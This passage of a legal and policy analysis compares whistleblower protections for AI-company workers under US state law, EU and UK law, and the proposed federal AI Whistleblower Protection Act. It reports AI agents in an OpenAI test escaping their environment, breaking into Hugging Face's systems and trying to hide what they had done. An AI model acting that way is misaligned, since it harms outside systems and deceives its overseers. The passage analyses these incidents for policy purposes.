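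Other parts of SB 5 are more helpful to employees who can identify a breach. From January 2027, a companion chatbot must have a protocol for users who express a clear risk of suicide. The general whistleblower law should protect an employee who reports to the authorities that her company's chatbot has no such protocol, even if she fears for only one user. As in the European Union, a specific rule about an ordinary harm can protect more reports than a broad-sounding clause about catastrophe.

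### If Congress overrides state AI laws

General whistleblower laws may also last longer than the clauses written for AI. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, Congress could override rules specific to AI and leave general employment law alone. New York and Illinois would then still have laws that protect reports of danger, while Connecticut would lose the only one described here.

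| State | Danger trigger in the general law | AI-specific danger clause | What the clause adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes, without a breach since January 2022 | None since the March 2026 amendment | Nothing now; the deleted section would have helped some outside testers and covered some less specific risks |
| Illinois | Yes, with a good-faith belief | Catastrophic risk, from January 2027 | No wider range of dangers, but limits on contracts and more internal channels |
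| Connecticut | No | Catastrophic risk without loss of control, since October 2026 | Protection for some reports of lawful dangers, with penalties of up to $1,000 |

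## The proposed federal AI whistleblower law

Congress could protect AI workers in every state who report dangers with a single law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House companion bill, H.R. 3460.

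### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would forbid employers to punish a worker for reporting any of three problems:

| Problem | Must someone have broken a law? | Must there be a danger? | Which AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation connected with AI | Yes, a federal one | No | Any |
| A failure to respond properly to a danger from AI | No | Yes | Any |
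| A security lapse that could let someone acquire AI technology | No | No | State of the art or better |

The link between the violation and AI can be very loose. The bill covers any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It would clearly cover an employee who reports that a bank's lending software illegally rejects women. But "committed during" seems to require only that the violation happen while AI is being developed, deployed or used. If a warehouse uses AI to track its stock and also breaks federal overtime rules, the bill, read literally, might protect a worker who reports the unpaid overtime. A judge would probably require a closer connection, although the bill doesn't define one.

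The danger clause takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the federal employees' statute and extends it to national security. That could protect employees who report harms that threaten no one's health. In California, a tester who feared that a model would steal $2 billion from banks would have to argue that the theft endangered public safety. Under the federal bill, she could also argue that an attack on the banks threatened national security.

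A worker who reports a security lapse doesn't have to explain what a thief would do with the technology. A report that anyone in the office could copy a leading model's weights would qualify. But the lapse must allow a person to acquire the technology. In the Hugging Face incident, the weakness let a model out of its test environment without necessarily letting anyone take it. A worker who had warned about that weakness would probably have had to rely on the danger clause.

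For all three problems, the worker needs a reasonable belief, not proof. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill's wording is "reasonably believes", so the tester who misread a scoring sheet would probably have no claim.

### No casualty count

Unlike California's law, the bill sets no threshold for casualties or damage and does not require the harm to happen in particular ways. The tester who feared for 49 hospital patients could use it, but federal courts would still ask how likely and how near the danger was. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

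They give an example of a disclosure the law should protect. A company's own tests show that its new model, with some manipulation, can plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company, which is racing its competitors, adds safeguards that employees think are easy to get around and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee reports this to a government agency.

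The property damage in this example is far below $1 billion, so under California's law the employee would need reason to fear more than 50 casualties. She would also have to show that the model could carry out the attacks without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill has neither requirement. But the safeguards the company added could cause her a different problem.

### The company's response

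Under the federal employees' statute, a worker only has to report a danger to be protected. Grassley's bill instead protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example could argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response. The employee would then have to defend both her belief that the model was dangerous and her belief that the safeguards were inadequate.

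The wording gives the least protection to people who report a danger early. Suppose a tester finds that a model will help plan an attack on a water system, and her manager dismisses her the same day she tells him. The company can argue that she reported only a danger, because it had not yet had time to respond badly. She would have a better claim if she had waited a month while her managers did nothing, and a safety law should not reward that delay.

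She might answer that the company had already failed, for instance by scheduling the release without testing for such attacks. The bill doesn't specify how much time a company should have, or even require that the failure be her own employer's. But she would be relying on a judge to interpret the bill generously.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, want Congress to delete the words about the response. They write that the wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, that it would take years of litigation to settle, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient". They describe the worker's task as a double burden of evidence, which is slightly too strong because a reasonable belief is enough on both points. Still, the worker would have to defend two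 beliefs, which is harder than defending one.

The nuclear cases suggest that employers might use the phrase to argue that they were already dealing with the danger. David Sanders lost partly because his plant was already fixing the badge problem. Judge Graber objected that the statute did not require managers to neglect a hazard before protecting a worker who reported it. That objection would be much weaker under Grassley's bill, which makes an inadequate response part of the definition.

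The drafters may have wanted to distinguish misconduct from facts about the technology, since any powerful model poses some danger and a company that manages it well has done nothing wrong. But the bill only stops companies from punishing people who report the danger, and a company that is handling the danger well loses little by keeping those people on.

### Any industry, and most workers

The federal bill, unlike California's danger clause, covers almost any business that pays someone for work, whether it develops AI or only uses it. So if an engineer at a power company notices that an AI system could overload the grid, she could report her employer's failure to deal with the danger.

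The bill makes an exception for any "common commercial product" that contains AI, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. If the brake engineer's company used machine learning to control its brakes, it might argue that a car is such a product. That argument looks weak, because the exception is in the definition of "artificial system", and the bill's definition of AI separately includes machine-learning techniques.

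The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any role, including those outside safety teams. They could report to their supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress.

Outside testers would have less protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an independent testing organisation is not employed by the company whose model she tests. If the testing organisation dismissed her for telling a regulator about the model, the bill should protect her, because it does not require the danger to come from her own employer. New York's general law is less clear about whether it must. The bill would give her no claim against the developer if it cut off her access to its models, because the developer does not pay her.

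The bill would also protect her internal reports only if she made them to someone at her own employer. If she warned the developer's staff directly, as would be natural for a tester, that warning might not be protected.

### Support and objections

Grassley has concentrated on secrecy, saying in Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* that non-disclosure agreements stop people who know something is wrong from coming to Congress. Under the bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights or force her into arbitration. A worker who won her case would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation.

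Bullock and Arnold, who work at LawAI, add that the law often takes years to catch up with new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster launched in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal, and courts were still ruling on its successors in 2005. They also think the bill would cost companies very little because it would not require them to run tests or delay releases.

They cite the US securities regulator, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, as evidence that insiders supply useful information even in a heavily regulated industry. The comparison is limited because Grassley's bill would not offer such payments.

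In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry. Companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, but the bill does not protect reports to the press or to competitors. The trade groups that opposed California's danger clause called almost the same phrase subjective, and they could make that argument against this bill. Businesses outside the AI industry might have a better objection, because if a court read "committed during" literally, the law could cover most disputes about federal rules at a company that used AI for one small task.

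### What AIWI would add

Apart from the wording about a company's response, the most important omission from Grassley's bill is state law. Congress has so far placed few duties on AI developers, so many of the breaches an employee might report are of state law. If a company broke the safety framework it published under SB 53, the bill would cover an employee's report only if she could also point to a danger or a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to extend the bill to violations of state AI laws.

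This gap would do limited harm in California, where the state's general whistleblower statute already covers such a report, but it would matter more to a colleague in a state with weaker protection. Gitau and colleagues also propose adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of people a worker may tell. The bill already refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without the word "federal", so a worker could argue that state agencies count.

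They also propose protecting a worker who goes public if earlier reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal is similar to rules in the EU's whistleblowing directive. They call such protection unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have it. Teresa Chambers, who was fired as chief of the Park Police after speaking to a newspaper, got her job back.

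Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to state that the bill's double back pay includes shares that a dismissed worker had not yet earned, because it might not cover them now. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, and would protect workers whose visas depend on their employer.

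### Grassley's attempt in September 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, LegisLetter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

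Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, before Congress went into recess, and it was still pending in early November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Any one senator can block a bill under this procedure (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*), so the failure is little evidence of how many senators oppose it. Talks on a wider bipartisan AI bill had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that senators might not be able to introduce that bill before the midterm elections.

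### The defence bill amendment

In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had already offered the proposal as an amendment to the yearly defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in Grassley's bill. If so, the amendment has no casualty threshold or list of catastrophic risks either.

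They also write that the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors as well as employees. Grassley's bill already covers independent contractors, so this cannot be a real difference between the two. Both differ from California's danger clause, which leaves contractors out.

Offering an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists at least 90 amendments that senators submitted to the same defence bill on 24 June alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill's contents, including new limits on chip sales to China. The whistleblower amendment could still become law through this bill, but only if the negotiators include it.

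### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a much larger proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues write that it has its own whistleblower protections, though they consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals.

The draft's duties may matter to whistleblowers as much as its protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the same month for mandatory third-party testing. Each new federal duty would give workers another violation to report under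 Grassley's bill, and they would not have to show any danger. California's general statute also covers breaches of federal law, so workers there could report these violations under it even if Grassley's bill never passed.

Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the House floor. The two put the rules on severe risks from frontier models into another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bills for a vote in December.

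For three years, the plan would also have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. Trahan's office said the plan would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Workers would then have had to rely on federal duties instead of the state duties whose breach they can report. Depending on the wording, the override might also have removed California's danger clause.

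By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This standard would be harder to apply to whistleblower clauses than to incident-reporting deadlines, because one law may cover more dangers while another covers more workers. Grassley's bill avoids the problem because it has no provision overriding state law, so a worker could use whichever law protected her better.

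Any of these bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Grassley's proposal because three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, but a new committee chair will decide whether to take it up.

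## Five AI safety concerns tested against the definitions

The table shows whether the laws of four places, as they stood in early December 2026, would probably protect workers at AI companies who raise any of five concerns. Workers have raised or could raise each of these. The table also covers Senator Grassley's federal bill, which Congress has not passed. The answers are the author's own readings of the wording, except where the text names a court decision. They assume that the worker reasonably believes the concern, tells a manager who can act on it, and works where the law applies. The EU column uses the Directive's minimum requirements, which some countries exceed.

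"Only with a breach" means the worker must reasonably believe someone has broken a law or, in the EU and UK, is sufficiently likely to break one. "Uncertain" means both sides would have a serious argument.

| Concern | California | New York | EU | UK | Federal bill | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents under test may break into outside systems | Only with a breach | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably | Hazard type; severity in California |
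| A chatbot feature endangers minors | Only with a breach | Probably | Only with a breach | Yes | Probably | Existing legal duty |
| A contractor finds that a model gives expert help towards a biological weapon | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Uncertain | Probably | The worker's status |
| A robot could seriously injure one person | Only with a breach | Probably | Only with a breach | Yes | Probably | Severity in California; legal duty in the EU |
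| A company cut safety tests short, but the researcher names no hazard | Only with a breach | Probably not until January 2027 | Probably | Only with a breach | Probably not | Specificity, then existing legal duty |

### Agents that may leave the test environment

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as the most serious of several hacks by OpenAI's agents that summer.

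Suppose an employee had warned her manager in June that this could happen. When Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected her, they assume she believed the system posed a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. That may be the hardest part to establish. A break-in at a software company can expose data and cost money without endangering anyone's health or safety, so a New York court might decide she had reported the wrong kind of harm. Her claim would be much stronger if she had explained how the agents could reach a hospital's network.

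California's Act lists this type of hazard, including both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control. But a single break-in would also have to threaten enough harm to pass the catastrophic-risk threshold, and the words "outside systems" imply far less harm.

She could try to report a breach instead. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* calls the hacks "potentially illegal", but hacking laws usually depend on intent, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in. The company could also argue that no violation had happened yet in June. Her position would be stronger if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to isolate agents under test and she knew the isolation was faulty.

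An earlier test might also have given her something to report. According to KJZZ, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. Such deception can count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, and LawAI points out that deception is the only kind of incident a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. If OpenAI had seen a reportable case in the spring and not reported it, any employee could have reported that failure.

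In the EU, the answer depends on the unsettled question of how far the AI Act's duties apply to testing before release.

A British worker could say that the test would lead to a crime, and a reasonable mistake about the criminal law would not count against her. But under the *Kraus* reading of "likely", she would have to believe that a break-in would probably happen, and few people could have said that in June.

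The federal bill suits her best. It covers dangers to national security as well as public safety, and the U.S. Senate text includes "an intelligent software agent" in its definition of AI. She would still have to show that the company had failed to respond properly, for example by going ahead with the test after her warning.

### A chatbot feature and minors

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote rules and safeguards for how people use its products. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* retells a *Wall Street Journal* report that Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed a planned mode for sexually explicit conversations. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak, including those meant to keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January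 2026 after a leave of absence, alleging sex discrimination against a male employee. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised.

A California court would probably treat the manager's two objections separately. The general whistleblower statute should protect her for saying that a chatbot is producing illegal images of children, if she reasonably believes it. It is less likely to protect her for saying that lawful erotica will reach teenagers, unless she can identify a rule about what minors may see. The danger clause would not help with either objection, because the harm would come from separate conversations, not a single incident.

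Since the EU AI Act's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, an employee in Paris who reports that a chatbot's safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material are too weak is reporting a breach of the Act. The ban was not yet in force in January, when OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, so she would have had to rely on another rule. The ban also does not cover her wider worry about teenagers and erotica.

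In the UK she could report a danger to the health of "any individual" without citing a rule, and a risk to children would easily pass the public-interest test. New York's general law probably covers the same objection if she names the safeguard that fails and the harm she expects. Under the federal bill, she could argue that the company failed to respond to the danger when it launched the feature despite her objection.

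She would also have some evidence that her belief was reasonable. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the company's own advisory council on well-being and AI had asked it to reconsider the launch.

Even under the broadest definition, the worker in such a case would still have to show that her objection helped cause her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove that Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. If she brought a claim, much of the hearing would probably concern the discrimination allegation.

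### A contractor and a biological weapon

Suppose a red-teamer on a six-month contract finds that a model already on sale gives expert help with making a biological weapon. This danger fits most of the definitions well. California lists it as a cause of catastrophic risk, and few judges in New York or London would doubt that it threatens people's safety. But the law may not protect her, because she is a contract worker.

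Neither California statute protects the contract tester who obtained the results unless she can persuade a court that she is an employee. A permanent colleague responsible for the same risk could report the same results and be protected. LawAI notes that SB 53 also does not protect outside evaluators who take part in government investigations. If the colleague's report leads the Attorney General to contact the tester, the developer could end her contract for cooperating.

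British law covers "workers", including many people without an employment contract. But the tester may not be covered if she runs her own business and the developer is one of her clients.

In New York she is probably protected if the developer hired her directly. The EU Directive also covers contractors, but she must connect the danger to a legal duty. She could report that the company has breached Article 55 by failing to mitigate a systemic risk. The company would have a defence if it had already found the same weakness and added safeguards, but she could reasonably believe the safeguards were inadequate if she had just got past them.

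The federal bill would protect her as well. It would also forbid an employer to blacklist contractors, which matters because a company can punish a contractor without dismissing her if it tells others in the industry not to hire her. She would have to give the developer some chance to respond before she could say that it had failed to respond.

### A robot that could injure one person

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull. He also says that one had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator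 door during a malfunction (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling or settlement since.

British law would easily cover his warning, because the risk of fracturing one person's skull is a danger to an individual. LawAI says New York's law also covers significant harm to a single person. A company there could argue that a robot still in its laboratory endangers only staff, who are not "the public". But in the federal employees' cases, the board protected workers who reported dangers to colleagues, and a New York judge might follow those decisions.

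The warning doesn't meet the severity threshold in California's danger clause, which applies only to frontier developers anyway. Gruendel must therefore rely on a breach of law, and his complaint suggests at least two. According to Gizmodo, he says he found in his first week that the company had "no formal safety procedures" and no incident-reporting system. If workplace safety law required those procedures, their absence was a violation.

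The other possible breach concerns investors. Gruendel prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and he says the company "gutted" it in the month it closed a large funding round. He believes this could have misled the investors and might amount to fraud. His report of this could qualify under the general statute even though his main worry was the robot's strength.

The EU Directive does not cover workplace safety, so an engineer's protection can depend on who would be hurt. The Directive covers a report that a robot breaks product-safety rules and endangers customers, but it may not cover a report that the robot endangers only the colleague who tests it. Irish law also protects reports of danger to any individual, so an engineer in Ireland could report the danger to her colleague and be protected.

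The federal bill would probably cover Gruendel's warning. Its definition of AI includes an "embodied robot", and it sets no minimum level of harm. He also alleges that executives treated his warnings as obstacles, which is close to the failure to respond that the bill requires.

### Safety tests that ended early

A researcher tells her manager that the company stopped its safety tests too soon. She cannot name a hazard, partly because the tests that might have found one were cut short. New York's danger trigger and the federal bill both require a specific danger, so they probably do not protect her. British law does not use the word "specific", but her information must tend to show that someone is in danger, and an unfinished test may not be enough.

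A suit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed against the company in a California state court on 9 June 2026 illustrates the difficulty (Berg 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). According to the Financial Express article *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says he objected to inadequate testing of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and warned that releasing it without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts and could help to spread weapons of mass destruction. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, more than three months before California's danger clause took effect. The companies he sued had not commented when the Financial Express article appeared.

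Kim alleges that his supervisor ignored instructions from Elon Musk, the company's owner, to set up safety processes. An owner's instructions are not law, so ignoring them would not be a violation that an employee could report. Kim also alleges that the supervisor misrepresented a model's metrics to avoid testing that EU rules required. That would break the law, but California's general statute covers only federal, state and local law. Kim's warning about unlawful acts may have a better chance of protection if he can link it to American rules against discrimination.

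**A published promise can turn a general safety concern into a reportable violation.** Suppose a large frontier developer's safety framework promises three weeks of testing before each release, and the researcher sees her manager stop after nine days. She reports a violation of SB 53 if she writes that the framework promised three weeks and the company tested for nine days. Writing only that the company rushed the tests would identify neither a danger nor a breach. Any employee in California can report this violation, whatever her role and even if the model is harmless. If the company then claimed to have finished the tests, the researcher could also report a false statement.

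California's duty to follow a framework applies only to large frontier developers. LawAI identified OpenAI as the only publicly known one in January 2026, so an xAI employee could not have relied on the duty at that time. New York's similar duty begins on 1 January 2027. A researcher in London might be able to rely on the California duty, because section 43B covers breaches of another country's law. The federal bill would not help her, because it covers only violations of federal law.

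In the EU she may not need a promise, because leaving the tests unfinished can itself breach Article 55. She would have to explain why the remaining tests were necessary for a proper assessment.

A promise made outside the framework is less useful. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company would give outside evaluators more access. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, and in a public letter they urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside evaluation. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had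 violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the company remains committed to outside evaluators.

An employee who learned that OpenAI planned to abandon that commitment could report a breach only if she found the commitment in the company's framework or could show that Altman's announcement of it was materially misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

She may also lose her protection if she takes even a well-documented danger to a private safety organisation, because the California and New York laws and the federal bill do not name such organisations as recipients. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", KJZZ reported. According to the letter, the researchers coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

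### Which concerns the laws protect

None of the five concerns has clear protection under every law in the table. Part of the objection about minors comes closest, because an employee who has seen a chatbot produce child sexual abuse material can report it in all four places, and the federal bill would cover her too. A permanent member of the safety team who reported the finding about a biological weapon would also have protection almost everywhere.

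The worker's location matters most for concerns about the robot and about the chatbot's less clearly illegal effects on teenagers. In Britain, and probably in New York, describing the danger is enough for the worker to be protected. In California, or under the EU's minimum standard, the worker must identify a rule that the company has broken.

California's danger clause does not clearly protect any of the five reports as described, although legislators wrote it for AI. The contractor has the wrong status, the researcher has no specific danger to report, and the harm the other three workers fear is too small. Workers in California have to rely mainly on protection for reporting breaches of law, including breaches of the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

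Of the five concerns, the complaint about unfinished tests is protected least often. Only the EU is likely to protect it without a separate promise or rule, and the federal bill would probably leave it out too. The warning about AI agents is more likely to be protected, but an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in could not have counted on protection in any of the four places.

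## What narrow and broad definitions cost a reporting system

Somebody has to separate grave safety concerns from minor ones. Under a narrow law, workers do much of this sorting before they report anything, and a worker who judges wrongly may lose her job. A broad law leaves more of the sorting to the office that receives the reports. The office risks less if it judges wrongly, but it may receive far more reports than it has time to investigate.

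### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose workers at AI companies have 1,000 concerns about their employers in a year, and 10 of those concerns are grave. A government office has time for 60 investigations, and it always finds the problem when it investigates a grave concern.

For example, workers might make 20 reports under a narrow law, 4 of them about serious problems. The office could investigate all 20, find the 4 serious problems and have time left over. A broad law might bring in 300 reports, 9 of them about serious problems. If the office could investigate only one report in five, the number of serious problems it found would depend on how it chose which reports to investigate.

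| Law | Reports | Grave reports | How the office chooses | Grave problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 4 | Investigates every report | 4 |
| Broad | 300 | 9 | At random | 1.8 on average |
| Broad | 300 | 9 | Triage gets 80% of the grave reports into the 60 | 7.2 on average |

Triage means sorting reports by urgency and credibility before investigating them. With good triage, the office finds nearly twice as many grave problems under the broad law as under the narrow one, but without triage it finds fewer than half as many.

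Triage could be much less accurate than this and still be worthwhile. The office does as well under the broad law as under the narrow one if its 60 investigations include 4 of the 9 grave reports, or about 44%. Choosing at random would include 20%, so the staff need to do a little more than twice as well as chance. An office that couldn't sort reports at all would need about 133 investigations a year to find 4 problems.

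Sorting reports also takes time. If staff can read 10 reports in the time one investigation takes, reading all 300 uses half the year's capacity and leaves time for 30 investigations. To find 4 problems in those 30, staff would have to choose which reports to investigate more than four times as well as chance.

The broad law looks good here partly because the example assumes that workers withhold six of the ten grave concerns under the narrow law. If they withheld only two, the office would find eight problems under the narrow law, more than it finds under the broad law with good triage.

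Under the broad law, the office still has the reports it did not investigate, an advantage that the totals leave out. If a second worker describes the same weakness a month later, the staff can go back to the first report, which might not have been made under a narrow law.

### Silence, delay and leaks

A worker who expects no protection may say nothing, and outsiders may never find the problem she saw. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, cite a study of reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, which found that employees uncovered 17% of them, more than auditors, the media or the US Securities and Exchange Commission did.

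A narrow law can also deter workers it protects from reporting, because they may not be sure it covers them. For example, a safety tester in California may be unable to tell whether a dangerous model would hurt 40 people or 400. LawAI expects that reducing this kind of uncertainty will lead more people to report, including some whom existing law already covers. If so, legislators could get more reports by clarifying the definition, even without broadening it.

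Other workers will report too late. The tester might spend six weeks running more experiments to estimate the casualties, while her company releases the model in the third week. Delay does harm even when the subject is fraud. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the agency reduced the awards of eight whistleblowers that year because they had waited unreasonably long to report. The agency wants early reports so that it can protect investors and collect evidence while doing so is easier.

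A worker without protection also has less reason to use official channels. If her employer learns that she wrote to a regulator, she can lose her job and have no legal claim. An anonymous message to a journalist gives her no legal protection either, but it may be harder to trace and is more likely to get a quick response. The journalist may then publish technical details that a regulator would have kept secret.

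The evidence on leaks is indirect. IZA World of Labor, a reference site on labour economics, lists fewer reports to the authorities and fewer announcements to the media among the benefits of internal whistleblowing procedures. That comparison is between having such procedures and not having them, rather than between broad and narrow legal protection. But procedures can keep workers from going to the press only if workers are willing to use them.

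Trade secret law creates a further problem for someone who reports a lawful danger. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A broad employment law might therefore stop a company from dismissing the tester for sending her results to the government, but not from suing her for disclosing them. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

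Finally, a narrow law gives an employer more conditions to dispute. A court might spend months on the conditions in California's danger clause without considering whether the model was dangerous. Moberly's study of early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints shows how often such arguments can succeed. Broad laws also produce disputes, as the British public-interest test has, but they usually give the employer fewer conditions to dispute.

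### What the SEC's tip counts show

Critics of broad laws usually object that reports will overwhelm the office that receives them. The SEC seems to be a good example, since it received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025.

About 12,000 of those tips came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 in fiscal 2024. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, a law firm article, the same two sent about 7,000 in fiscal 2023, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of those years. All the growth between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 therefore came from the two people. The number from everyone else rose clearly only in fiscal 2025, to about 15,000.

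National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* puts the total number of tips for fiscal 2026 at about 26,000, a small fall. Tips from ordinary whistleblowers could have risen further or declined, depending on how many the most prolific senders contributed.

These figures measure the volume of reports, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a broad definition. The SEC's programme covers a fairly narrow subject, possible violations of securities law. It also pays successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and the chance of a large payment probably attracts many speculative tips. Even a programme with such a narrow subject could receive thousands of reports from one determined person. A legislature could also protect reports on many subjects without offering rewards.

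Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, tips to the SEC rose from about 18,000 to 26,000, while its enforcement actions fell from 784 to 348. The agency says it deliberately brought fewer cases to concentrate on serious violations, so the decline doesn't establish that more tips made it less effective. In fiscal 2026 it also awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers, up from about $60 million to 48 people a year earlier. These awards show that useful tips got through, but not how well the agency handled its most recent reports, because awards often come years after a tip.

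The number of tips may keep growing whatever the law covers. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers see AI leading to a surge of tips, some of which may eventually produce "compelling" cases. If people write their reports with chatbots, offices will also find it harder to judge a report by its prose, because a careless person can submit a polished one.

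### When more reports carry less information

A large number of weak reports takes up time and can also hide the serious ones. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) models this problem with banks, which monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. The government uses the reports to decide whom to investigate, and it fines banks that fail to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, a bank protects itself by reporting transactions that it hardly suspects. The government then learns less from the reports, even though there are more of them, because the truly suspicious transactions are harder to pick out.

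The model depends on silence costing a bank more than an unnecessary report. Most workers face the opposite incentives, since they can lose their jobs for speaking up and nobody fines them for keeping quiet. Protection from retaliation makes reporting less risky but doesn't penalize silence. Takáts's argument applies better to the rules that require AI developers to report safety incidents, because a company that feared large penalties might report every minor malfunction to the state.

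Even among banks, stronger pressure does not always produce worse reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, examined how reporting changed at Italian banks after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action after the inspection. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to the fear raised by the "crying wolf" argument. This study also concerns pressure to report, not the range of subjects that reports may cover.

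Mechtenberg and colleagues came closer to the situation of an employee. They ran a laboratory experiment at the University of Hamburg with 648 participants, nearly all of them students. In each of 30 rounds, the participants formed new groups of four:

- An employer could break a rule and gain 50 points, at the expense of a third party.
- An employee saw what the employer did and could ask for an investigation.
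- A prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked, and decided whether to pay for an investigation that would reveal the truth.
- The third party made no decisions but lost points if the employer broke the rule.

The employer then decided whether to replace the employee with an outsider. Half the employees were less productive than the outsider, so their employers had a reason to dismiss them. In one version of the game, employers could dismiss anyone, but in another they couldn't dismiss an employee who had asked for an investigation, even if the employee had no grounds for asking.

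| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
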